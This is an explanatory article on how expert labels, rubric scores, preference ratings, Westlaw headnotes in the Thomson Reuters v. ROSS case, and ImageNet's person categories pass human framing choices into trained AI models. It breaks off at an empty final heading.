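# What AI models inherit from expert labels, headnotes and taxonomies, compared with raw text

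## How expert judgement enters a model

Developers train AI models on raw text and on material that experts have curated. Raw text is text as its authors wrote it, such as web pages, books, court opinions and hospital notes, with no labels, summaries or ratings added for training, though a developer may have filtered it. In expert curation, people with professional training select, summarise, classify, label or score the material a model will learn from. For example, a lawyer might summarise a ruling, or a radiologist might grade an X-ray. Researchers call a person who labels material an annotator, or a rater if the person scores a model's output.

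A model can learn facts quickly from curated material. It can also learn the makers' decisions about what to mention, which categories to use and where to set the boundaries between them.

### What an expert adds to a patient record

*Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text*, a study of clinical notes, includes an invented fragment of a hospital record. In it, Mrs Smith's lungs are clear, her abdomen is soft, her hematocrit (the share of her blood that is red cells) is 29.4, and staff have used lamps to warm her. Her temperature on the evening she arrived was "again found to be low at 96.5" degrees Fahrenheit. An expert can add a summary, a category, a label or a score to a record like this.

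The fragment comes from a discharge summary. Clinicians write these summaries by searching the patient's record by hand for pertinent information, and about 80% of that record is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. A clinician has therefore already judged the soft abdomen worth mentioning and left out many other entries.

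Experts assign codes to a hospital stay from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a fixed list of diagnoses and procedures. MIMIC-III, a public database of about sixty thousand intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital, includes these codes for every admission. A condition with no code of its own has to go under the nearest one.

A label records the answer to a question someone asks about a record for a particular purpose, such as whether a patient's temperature was abnormally low. A score places the record on a scale. Clinicians at Salford Royal Hospital in England checked 1,876 discharge summaries in this way, taking an average of 8 minutes 35 seconds each. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* uses three short fields from that exercise, each of which the clinicians had rated Poor, Good or Perfect. Court opinions receive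 the same kinds of additions, starting with headnotes, which are an editor's short statements of the opinion's points of law.

### From record to training data

A language model first learns from raw text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the words "her temperature was again found to be", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one the author wrote. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word on the page serves as the answer. The author's choice of "low" reflects a judgement, but the model learns it mixed with the judgements of everyone else who wrote about temperatures.

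Expert additions enter mostly at later stages of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the whole recipe of a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which gives an idea of the proportions. The developers pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then used 100 billion tokens of more selective data for "midtraining" and another 50 or 100 billion to teach it to handle long documents. After that came supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the tendencies behind those that earn a high reward. The stages overlap, since the midtraining mix already contained instructions and worked reasoning. Not all the late material comes from experts, because other models generated some of it.

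An expert's summary becomes the target of a fine-tuning example, with the full record as input. The model is still predicting words, but it now learns which parts of a record to leave out. For a category or a label, the target is just a code or a "yes". *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, for instance, reports fine-tuning models on 10,000 discharge summaries and judging accuracy on the four highest-priority codes in each, a choice that adds a further decision about what matters.

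A score can be a number for the model to predict, or it can be the reward in reinforcement learning. Experts increasingly build such scores from a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual form of the reward for a response y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here s is the response's score on criterion cₖ and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. An expert who writes a rubric therefore chooses both the criteria and their weights. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts gave each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to 10 and reserved weights of 8 and above for criteria that a response must meet to avoid failing. Independent experts then agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This doesn't show that they would have written the same ones, because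 a reviewer can accept a criterion they would never have thought of.

This work is expensive. For the health test HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Every question in *LexRubric* (2026), a legal test, went through three rounds with three different legal experts, who each earned $44.10 to $73.50 per question. Such costs are one reason expert datasets often rely on few people.

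### Why a model copies its annotators

Suppose staff at two hospitals label records by whether the patient's temperature is low. North Hospital counts anything under 96.8°F as low, while South Hospital uses 95°F. Mrs Smith's temperature is 96.5°F, which is low by North's rule but not by South's. If each staff member mislabels one record in ten, North's staff label hers "low" with probability 0.9 and South's with probability 0.1.

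A model that learns from the pooled labels, without knowing who supplied which, approximates a mixture:

p(y|x) = Σₐ p(a|x) · p(y|x, a)

The probability of label y for record x is the average of each annotator's probability of giving x that label, weighted by the chance that the annotator was the one who labelled a record like x. If North supplies 60% of the labels, the probability for Mrs Smith is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If North supplies 90%, it rises to 0.82, even though the patient and both hospitals' rules are unchanged.

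The standard training loss, −log q, pulls the model towards this number, where q is the probability the model gave to the label in the data. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) derives the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's raw scores. Averaged over the annotators' labels, it is q − p, the model's probabilities minus the annotators'. A model that puts Mrs Smith at 0.70 is pushed down in proportion to 0.12, one that puts her at 0.50 is pushed up in proportion to 0.08, and the average push is zero only at 0.58. Her true condition affects this calculation only through the labels.

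Their experiments used 10,000 small photographs, each with a record of how many people chose each of ten labels. Networks trained on the full spread of labels predicted that spread much better than networks trained on the majority label (an average loss of 0.51 against 0.73). When the two researchers shuffled the spreads among the photographs, accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) goes further, treating the spread of labels as the ground truth wherever the uncertainty is genuine. That seems too strong in Mrs Smith's case, because 0.58 accurately describes a labelling workforce, which is not what her doctor wanted to know about.

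The term p(a|x) matters because, if North's notes have a recognisable style, a model can in effect identify which hospital a record came from and answer by the local rule, near 0.9 for one hospital's notes and near 0.1 for the other's. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found a similar effect in three language datasets whose examples were written by crowd workers. Telling a model which worker wrote each example raised its accuracy on all three, in one case from 52.2% to 56.4%, though on another the gain was small enough to be chance. The model could also often recognise the workers who wrote the most examples from their writing alone. In the dataset with the fewest writers (84), accuracy fell by up to 23 points on questions from people absent from the training data.

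A model could score lower on questions from workers missing from its training set because those questions are harder. To test this, Geva and colleagues moved a few examples by the busiest workers into the training set. Scores on those workers' remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, which suggests that the drop came from the workers' writing habits. Scores barely changed in the third dataset, which had about 400,000 examples by 380 people. The workers were not experts and the model, BERT, is old, but expert datasets also commonly rely on a few busy annotators.

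### Preference training

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from preference training, which makes a language model more likely to produce the kinds of replies people rated higher. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. In the standard method, a second model, the reward model, learns a utility u for every reply, such that the probability of a rater choosing reply a over reply b is e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce replies with high utility. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the rated pairs.

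Here too, the data usually leave out the raters' identities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the resulting ranking of replies follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often, on average, it beats the others, regardless of how strongly people feel. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot with mostly well-off users, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For instance, if 80% of users gain one unit of benefit from dropping the topic and 20% lose ten, users lose 1.2 units on average, but dropping it still wins the vote by 80 to 20.

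### Slips and conventions

Annotators can disagree randomly or systematically, and the two kinds of disagreement have opposite effects on a model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random error as variation that does not push labels consistently in any direction, and systematic error as a consistent, predictable departure from what the labels should measure. Systematic disagreement between annotators is also consistent in direction, whether or not anyone is in error.

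With enough labels, random errors almost disappear. Several staff members at each hospital could label Mrs Smith independently, with the majority deciding. At North, a single label is "low" 90% of the time, but the majority label is "low" 97.2% of the time with three labels, 99.1% with five and 99.97% with eleven. The same figures hold for "not low" at South. Because the extra labels make each dataset follow its own hospital's rule more closely, the two hospitals now contradict each other almost every time, whereas single labels would sometimes have matched by accident.

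Real disagreement often persists, as it does with the hospitals' rules. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another and found that people still disagreed as more ratings were collected. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites this result as evidence against treating all disagreement as noise.

### Measuring agreement

The usual summary of how far two annotators agree is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. Say two experts label 100 items. Both say yes to 40 and both say no to 30. On the remaining 30 they split: the first expert alone says yes to 15 and the second alone says yes to the other 15. Observed agreement is 70 out of 100, or 0.70. Each expert said yes 55 times, so two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505 of the items. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of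 the most there could be:

κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers who work with labelled language data have long treated 0.8 as good and 0.67 as tolerable, so 0.39 is low by their standards.

If the first expert is instead more lenient and alone says yes to all 30 disputed items, observed agreement is still 0.70. But the experts now say yes to 70 and 40 items respectively, so chance agreement falls to 0.46. Kappa therefore rises to 0.44, even though the disagreement is now entirely one-sided.

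Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed why it matters whether labelling errors are random or systematic. They generated 3,000 artificial items with known true labels, corrupted the labels, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, even at very low kappa, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn. When the simulated annotator instead overused one particular label, the network overused it too, and at low kappa its measured accuracy was too high because the test labels had the same fault. If the link between features and labels was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8. The simulation is simple, with a single feature and five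 labels, but that is enough to produce the effect.

Other statistics suit other kinds of data. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, provided every item gets the same number of labels. For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation is the share of total variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, and it can be used when labels are missing or when some disagreements are larger than others. All of these statistics measure consistency, but James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that consistent annotators may still be measuring the wrong thing. Experts of similar background can agree closely because they share a bias.

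### Error, framing choice and inherited value

If Mrs Smith's summary gave her temperature as 95.6 when the thermometer read 96.5, that would be a factual error, and anyone with the chart could correct it. Deciding whether 96.5 counts as low is a framing choice, meaning a decision that the facts alone do not settle about what to mention, which category to use, what question to ask or where to draw a line. North's higher cut-off catches more patients in trouble but raises more false alarms, so whoever chose it weighed one harm against another. An inherited value is a trained model's stable tendency to treat some things as more important, severe or acceptable than others, which researchers can trace to the model's training source.

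Counting disagreements is not enough to tell errors from framing choices, but one way to do so is to look at annotators' reasons. In HateXplain, a dataset of online posts, annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that on disputed posts at the border between "hate" and "offensive", most pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted largely the same words, and some exactly the same ones. Careless reading is therefore a poor explanation for their disagreement.

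Another method is to ask people to judge the same items again. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, momentary slips, and real differences of interpretation. The team tested this scheme on 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had labelled the pairs and explained their labels, then re-judged them two months later without knowing whose explanations they were reading. The odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. Yet annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own earlier labels on those items, as one would expect if they had different standards. With only four annotators and one task, the result is suggestive at best, and the first finding is partly circular because the team derived its measure of ambiguity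 from the labels themselves. Chew and colleagues also point out that two people may agree reliably because they share a shortcut.

Showing that a model inherited a judgement from its labels requires an experiment on models. The cleanest experiment changes only the label source (whose judgement, or which measured outcome, supplies the labels), keeps the items, model and training procedure the same, and compares what the trained models do with new items. For example, researchers could train one model on North's labels and another on South's, then show both models new patients at 96.5°F. If the first model calls these temperatures low and the second does not, and the gap is wider than the gap between two training runs on the same hospital's labels, the difference came from the labels. A single model's agreement with its annotators is much weaker evidence, because both may be right, or the model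 may have learned the same convention from raw text. Comparing two companies' chatbots is weaker still, because they differ in raw text, model size and nearly everything else.

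## Westlaw headnotes and the ROSS search engine

Many judicial opinions are long and deal with several points of law, so for more than a century American publishers have added summaries and index entries to help lawyers find the opinions they need. In the 2010s a start-up called ROSS Intelligence used Thomson Reuters's summaries to train a legal search engine. Thomson Reuters sued, and the public court record describes in unusual detail how editors' choices became training labels.

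### Headnotes and Key Numbers

Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, displays headnotes above each opinion. Each headnote states one point of law and links to the passage it comes from. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes the instructions that Westlaw's editors follow. Editors should convey the most important points of an opinion, include only the facts essential to each point, and keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible. They generally follow the court's language, but the headnote must also make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion. The guidelines distinguish headnotes from statements of fact and from the judge's reasoning.

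The Key Number System, Westlaw's index, divides the law into more than 400 topics and each topic into numbered points. Editors file headnotes under these numbers, so a lawyer who finds one useful headnote can look up its number to find similar points from other courts.

Two editors could follow all these rules and still write different headnotes, because the rules don't settle which points are most important or which facts are essential. Even a faithful paraphrase involves some choice. In a 2025 ruling for the trial court, the District of Delaware, Judge Stephanos Bibas set a real headnote beside its source, a 1991 Supreme Court decision on copyright. The Supreme Court had written that originality means "only" that the author created the work independently, without copying it from elsewhere, and that it has "at least some minimal degree of creativity". The editor kept both requirements but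 dropped "only", "at least" and the contrast with copying. The headnote states the same law without the words that stressed how little the test requires. The training question based on this headnote followed the editor's wording and omitted those words too.

ROSS put more weight on how little the editors change. It argued in a brief, reported by Law360, that West Publishing, the Thomson Reuters unit behind Westlaw, trains them to depart from the judge's language as little as possible. Judge Emil Bove was not persuaded. The Third Circuit's transcript of the appeal hearing, *Thomas Reuters Enterprise Centre GMBH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inct* (2026), shows him discussing a headnote that ROSS had presented as close to a straight copy. The editor had picked three sentences out of a paragraph, removed the citations and condensed the rest, and Bove thought this showed a judgement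 about what was salient.

### How headnotes became training labels

ROSS's engine took a question in plain language and answered only with passages quoted from a bank of about ten million opinions. The engine needed examples to learn which passages answer which questions, so ROSS hired LegalEase Solutions to make them.

LegalEase and a subcontractor, Morae Global, wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters labelled by how well they answered the question. A "great" passage was completely responsive, a "good" one mostly responsive, a "topical" one somewhat responsive and an "irrelevant" one not responsive. Every memo needed at least one of each. ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, told the Third Circuit that the wrong answers were essential because a model learns from the contrast.

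LegalEase's drafters based their questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which offered "an easy way" to frame the questions, according to evidence that Montgomery-Reeves quotes. They most often gave the label "great" to the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Westlaw's editors had therefore already chosen the point of law, its wording and, in most cases, the best answer. The drafters chose which headnotes to use and found the weaker passages.

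An invented case shows how much can depend on the editor. Ms Alder rents a third-floor flat. In November she writes twice to her landlord about a loose rail on the shared staircase, and the landlord does nothing. In January the rail gives way and she falls. The court writes that a landlord does not guarantee a tenant's safety, but that a landlord who knows of a defect in a shared staircase and does not repair it must pay for the harm. Two pages later it cuts her damages by 30%, because she also knew about the rail and used the stairs carelessly.

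The editor writes this headnote: "A landlord who knows of a defect in a common stairway and fails to repair it is liable to a tenant whom it injures." The headnote leaves out the letters, the dates and the remark about guarantees. A memo drafter then rewrites it as a question: "Is a landlord who knows of a defect in a common stairway and fails to repair it liable to a tenant whom it injures?" Next, the drafter collects four passages.

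| Passage | Label |
|---|---|
| The sentence in Ms Alder's case about a landlord who knows of a defect | Great |
| Another court's holding that a landlord who ignored complaints about a dark hallway was liable for a fall | Good |
| A general statement that landlords must keep shared areas reasonably safe | Topical |
| A ruling on when a landlord may keep a deposit | Irrelevant |

The editor might instead have thought the reduction in damages more important and written, "A tenant's own knowledge of a defect can reduce the damages for an injury." The question would then be about careless tenants, the passage two pages later would be labeled "great," and the sentence about the landlord's liability would be labeled "topical" at best. Both headnotes are accurate, but a model trained on labels from the first would learn to connect a fall on the stairs with what the landlord knew, while one trained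 on labels from the second would learn to connect it with what the tenant knew.

In practice Westlaw would probably have both headnotes, because its editors write several for most opinions. Davies mentioned one five-page opinion with ten. He also said that ROSS had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, so a LegalEase drafter looking for a convenient question would most likely have made the choice between landlord and tenant.

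### The lawsuit

Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a licence and sued in 2020, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. ROSS closed its service the following year, citing the cost of the case. In September 2023 Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the trial court, left the main questions to a jury. On 11 February 2025 he changed his mind and decided most of them himself. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes the decision as the first US ruling on whether training an AI system on copyrighted works is fair use.

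Bibas examined a batch of 2,830 headnotes that ROSS's expert had supplied. For each one, the matching memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the opinion. Bibas compared the question, headnote and opinion in each case, and found that for 2,243 headnotes no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's summary of the ruling, he also held that the editorial choices in the headnotes and the Key Number System made them original enough for copyright.

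Bibas compared an editor to a sculptor, who creates something by choosing what to cut away from a block of marble. The opinion, like the marble, belongs to nobody. He considered even a word-for-word headnote original, because choosing those words "expresses the editor's idea" about what the important point of law is (quoted in the ABA Journal).

The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the decision on 29 September 2026, holding that the headnotes have a "creative spark" and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. It did not adopt the sculptor argument in full. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court left open whether a verbatim headnote would qualify, because none of the 2,243 was verbatim. The court also did not rule on the originality of the Key Number System, because ROSS forfeited the issue by not disputing it in its briefs. Bibas's finding on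 the index has therefore never been tested on appeal.

Fair use permits some copying without permission. US courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. ROSS argued that it had turned headnotes into something new, because its users saw only quotations from judges. The court replied that both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and that ROSS meant to replace Westlaw. ROSS could also have written its questions from the ten million opinions it already had. The court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in Brinsa). ROSS took from Westlaw the editors' work of deciding which questions each opinion answers and how to phrase them.

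The case isn't over. On 7 October ROSS asked for more time to seek a rehearing before all the circuit's judges, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It filed the request in early November, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported. ROSS has also said it intends to go to the Supreme Court. Questions left for trial include whether any of the copyrights have expired and whether and how ROSS used the Key Numbers.

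### Is there only one way to state a point of law?

Three days after the ruling, Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that had filed a brief for ROSS, published an objection titled *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The rest of the title says the court "gets merger wrong". Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect an expression that is inseparable from its idea. When there are only one or a few sensible ways to say something, owning the words would amount to owning the idea. Applied to headnotes, the argument is that there are so few short, accurate ways to state a point of law that nobody should own any of them.

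Other supporters of ROSS attacked the sculptor comparison. According to the Disruptive Competition Project's summary of their briefs, they argued that the judge has already sculpted the opinion and an editor merely extracts facts from the finished work.

Bibas rejected the merger defence in 2025, and the Third Circuit's decision left Thomson Reuters' copyright in place. At the hearing, Montgomery-Reeves asked whether ROSS could have written its own questions from the same opinions, and Davies conceded that it could have. According to Brinsa's summary, the court considered the headnotes original because editors had to select the points of law and word them. The disputed headnotes also count against the merger argument, at least in its strict form. ROSS's expert picked them partly because the questions based on them differed significantly from the opinions. Each point of law therefore had at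 least two workable wordings, the judge's and the editor's, though Authors Alliance could still answer that two is very few.

A developer, unlike the court, needs to know whether the editor's choice changes what a model learns. Two wordings may differ enough for copyright and still train nearly the same model, because language models treat close paraphrases alike. A headnote copied word for word from an opinion adds no new wording, but it can determine which passage becomes the "great" answer. ROSS's supporters rightly note that an opinion is already one judge's selection of facts and issues. A model trained on unannotated opinions therefore learns judges' framing choices instead of editors'.

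### What ROSS's model could have inherited

Copyright requires very little creativity, and Bove said at the hearing that everyone agreed the headnotes were not remarkably creative. So the finding that the headnotes are original shows that editors made choices, but not that those choices were large or biased in any direction.

The figure of 2,243 headnotes doesn't capture the editors' full influence. If ROSS used 0.08% of 28 million headnotes, it used about 22,400, ten times as many. Copying was easiest to prove for the 2,243 because the memo question followed the headnote rather than the opinion. Where a headnote stayed close to the opinion's wording, a court comparing the texts could not tell which one the drafter had copied, but an editor had still chosen the point and linked the headnote to the passage.

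The editors more likely influenced the questions than the labels, because much of the labelling probably involved no judgement that lawyers would dispute. If the question is whether a landlord who ignores a broken stair is liable, for example, most lawyers would agree that a passage saying so is a great answer and that a ruling on deposits is irrelevant.

Drafters wrote these questions from headnotes, which editors had written from passages in judges' opinions, and those passages then became the right answers. A real client's problem comes with details such as letters, dates and a tenant who was carrying shopping, rather than as a paraphrase of a judge's sentence. Westlaw's guidelines also keep reasoning out of headnotes and allow only essential facts. If ROSS's engine inherited anything from the editors, it was plausibly a tendency to rank passages that state a rule in general terms above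 passages that explain the rule or describe similar facts. That would suit a lawyer who wants something to cite, but not one who needs to know how courts treat careless tenants.

Davies told the court that the engine had learned to "think like a lawyer" from a tiny share of the headnotes and could answer any legal question. If he was right, the habits built into about 25,000 memos spread to searches across ten million opinions. But this was advocacy, and the court did not need to check it. The lawsuit documents a route by which the editors' work could reach the model, but not how much the model inherited, because it included no test of what the engine tended to rank first or of how a differently trained engine would have behaved.

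Researchers could measure this by having lawyers write a second set of questions from the same opinions without seeing the headnotes, then training one engine on each set and comparing their rankings for real clients' questions. They could also compare publishers, because LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, writes its own headnotes for many of the same opinions. After this ruling, though, it would be safer to get a licence first.

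### How legal indexes steer lawyers

Legal scholars worried about the influence of indexes before anyone trained a neural network on them. In *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?*, Richard Delgado and Jean Stefancic (1989) examined the Library of Congress subject headings, the *Index to Legal Periodicals* and West's digests, which arrange headnotes by Key Number. They compared them to the double helix of DNA because each reproduces existing categories. A lawyer with a familiar claim finds precedents listed under a heading, but a new kind of claim has no heading, so the lawyer is tempted to recast it as one that the index covers. If the lawyer does so, the next opinion also uses the old category, and an editor files it there.

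A patient whose condition has no diagnostic code faces a similar difficulty, but a legal index has a stronger feedback effect because precedents help decide later cases. Delgado and Stefancic supported their argument with examples and didn't measure how many claims lawyers had abandoned or reshaped. Publishers add topics once courts have issued enough opinions on them, so an index can delay a new idea without blocking it.

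Full-text search can find any word in an opinion without an editor's help, but the cases it returns first depend on the database. *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Susan Nevelow Mart, 2017) compared the top ten results for 50 searches on six legal databases, each limited to the same kinds of cases. On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's results, and only about 7% appeared in all six. About 67% of Westlaw's results and 57% of Lexis's were relevant, compared with roughly 40% for the four newer services.

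Westlaw and Lexis are also the two services with the longest history of editorial work, so the result is consistent with headnotes making search better. It doesn't prove this, because the companies also differ in their algorithms, their data on users' behaviour and their budgets. Mart does show that a lawyer's choice of database greatly affects which precedents they read. According to Montgomery-Reeves, Thomson Reuters has trained a search feature, WestSearch Plus, on its headnotes, so its editors' judgement may also reach lawyers who never look at a headnote.

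### Headnotes as target summaries

ROSS used headnotes as questions, but other developers use them as answers, training a model to read an opinion and write the headnote. The model therefore learns to reproduce the editor's selection. In *Unlocking Legal Knowledge*, Rolshoven and colleagues (2024) collected about 18,000 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court with their official headnotes and fine-tuned several small models on them. These models remained competitive with much larger commercial models that had seen at most one example. They could be useful for the hundreds of thousands of Swiss decisions that have no headnote, but they could also spread one court's idea of a ruling's main point to all of those decisions.

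Expert summaries can distort tests as well as training. *CaseSumm* (Heddaya and colleagues, 2025) pairs about 25,600 US Supreme Court opinions with their official summaries, known as syllabuses. Mistral 7B, a small open model, beat larger models on most automatic measures, which score a summary by its similarity to the syllabus. But legal experts found invented content in Mistral's summaries and preferred those of GPT-4, a larger model. Mistral had learned the style of a syllabus better than its accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the automatic scores would have chosen the worse summariser.

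Neither project trained separate models on two editors' summaries of the same rulings, so their results can't be used to distinguish particular editors' habits from the features of any good legal summary.

### Facts written by the court

Research on predicting court decisions also relies on summaries, often written by the court whose decision the model has to predict. In its judgments, the European Court of Human Rights recounts the facts before it applies the law. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, trained classifiers to predict whether the court had found a violation, using the earlier parts of judgments without the legal reasoning or the verdict. The classifiers were right 75% of the time on average across nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, compared with 50% for guessing.

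The court writes its account of the facts after hearing both sides, often already knowing how it will decide. It is likely to give more space to facts that support its conclusion, and it may omit facts that turned out not to matter. A classifier can pick up these traces of the decision and appear to predict it. In Ms Alder's case, the court will mention that she knew about the rail if it means to cut her damages, but may otherwise leave this out.

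Accuracy fell to between 58% and 68% when Medvedeva and colleagues trained on older cases and tested on later ones. Changes in the law and in the cases people bring are likely reasons for the drop. The court's hindsight can't explain it, because the court wrote the facts in both periods. The researchers also reached 65% using only the judges' surnames, so a model can score respectably without using the facts.

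In a later paper, *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023), the same three researchers reserve the word "forecasting" for work that uses only documents available before the decision. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) surveyed more than 150 papers that set out to predict court decisions and concluded that only about 7% did so. The limit to earlier documents matters most to a lawyer deciding whether to take a case, who has the client's letters and the other side's denials but no judge's account of which of them count.

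## ImageNet's categories for people

A Westlaw editor who files a headnote under a Key Number chooses from a list that other people drew up. Such a list, or taxonomy, reflects judgements about which differences to name and which things to group together, and anyone who labels items with it accepts those judgements. ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that played a large part in the rise of deep learning, is an unusually well-documented case because its maintainers later audited their own categories.

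### From a dictionary to labelled photographs

The ImageNet team set out in 2009 to illustrate the nouns of English. It took its categories from WordNet, a database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University had begun building by hand in 1985. WordNet groups words with the same meaning, such as "dogsled" and "dog sleigh", and arranges the groups in a hierarchy in which a coffee table is a kind of table.

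*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how the photographs were matched to these categories. The ImageNet team typed each category's name into image search engines, but only about 10% of the results were correct. More than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then checked over 160 million candidate pictures. A worker saw one category with its WordNet definition and clicked on every picture that contained an example of it. If enough workers agreed on a picture, it went into ImageNet.

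Workers could therefore reject a picture but not a category. Nobody asked them to describe a photograph in their own words or to judge whether a photograph can show that someone is a philanthropist.

WordNet's makers had good reason to include words like "snob", since a dictionary has to cover the insults people use. But labelling a stranger's holiday photograph "snob" insults that person in a way that defining the word does not. The ImageNet team reused the linguists' judgement about English vocabulary as a judgement about what people look like.

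### What the categories contained

Of the 21,841 categories in the full ImageNet, 2,832 were kinds of person. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen criticised these categories in an essay, *Excavating AI*. Many were harmless, such as "cheerleader" and "trumpeter", but others were racial slurs or judgments of character. Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob".

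They also objected to the hierarchy. ImageNet placed "hermaphrodite", an outdated word for intersex people, under "bisexual", and "bisexual" under "sensualist". Deleting every insult from the list would still leave "bisexual" under "sensualist", and training a model on the broader categories would teach it that bisexual people are a type of sensualist.

### The maintainers' audit

Yang and colleagues, who included ImageNet's co-creator Fei-Fei Li, started their audit in 2018, before the essay appeared. Twelve graduate students from four countries read the name and definition of each person category. They marked a category offensive if it was a slur or profanity, sensitive if it could offend when misapplied (religion and sexual orientation, for example), and otherwise safe. They were told to err on the side of caution.

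Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture each safe category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The audit team recommended against training on any category that averaged below 4.

| Outcome | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left | 158 | 133,697 |

The second test was meant to identify categories like "Bahamian". Search engines returned the most distinctive pictures, of people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Workers also agreed most readily on those pictures, so the agreement requirement, meant to keep errors out, favoured the stereotype.

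The audit also involved framing choices. The median rating was only 2.60, so the number of surviving categories depended heavily on the cut-off, which Yang and colleagues invite others to adjust. Raters gave "daughter" a perfect 5.0, although a photograph can't show that a woman is someone's daughter any more than it can show she is a philanthropist. They gave "peasant" 3.36 but "cotter", a word for a Scottish peasant, 1.70, probably because few of them knew the word.

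ImageNet (2021) announced that 2,702 categories had been removed from the official download, although the paper's figures give 2,674. Crawford and Paglen had welcomed the plan but, in a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found "friend" and "stranger" among the 158 remaining categories and argued that assigning people identities from their appearance is wrong in itself. That goes too far for some uses, such as a pool's safety system that needs to recognise swimmers, an example Yang and colleagues give. Unlike swimming, though, being a stranger isn't something a camera can see.

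### What a closed list does

A standard classifier has one output for each category on its list, and the outputs' probabilities add up to 1. Unless the developer adds an output for "none of these", the classifier has to assign every picture to one of the listed categories.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 test photographs of ImageNet's most popular subset, which has 1,000 categories. They found that 33.3% of the photographs needed several labels, 3.8% fitted no category, and about 12% of the original labels were wrong. When a photograph showed several things, its one official label typically came from the search query that had retrieved it, and often didn't name the most prominent object.

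The list also determines which differences a model is trained to distinguish. *WorldBench* (2026) points out that more than 120 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds. The only categories for people are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Training therefore penalises a model for confusing two terrier breeds but not for failing to tell a nurse from a surgeon, although the model might learn that difference anyway.

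Finally, the format hides which categories are contested. The model receives both "apple" and "snob" as a picture with a category number, and the training loss treats them alike. Luccioni and Crawford ask why a person hanging up laundry should be labeled a "washerwoman". The label "hanging up laundry" would describe the same photograph without classifying the person by a single chore.

### One photograph, two lists

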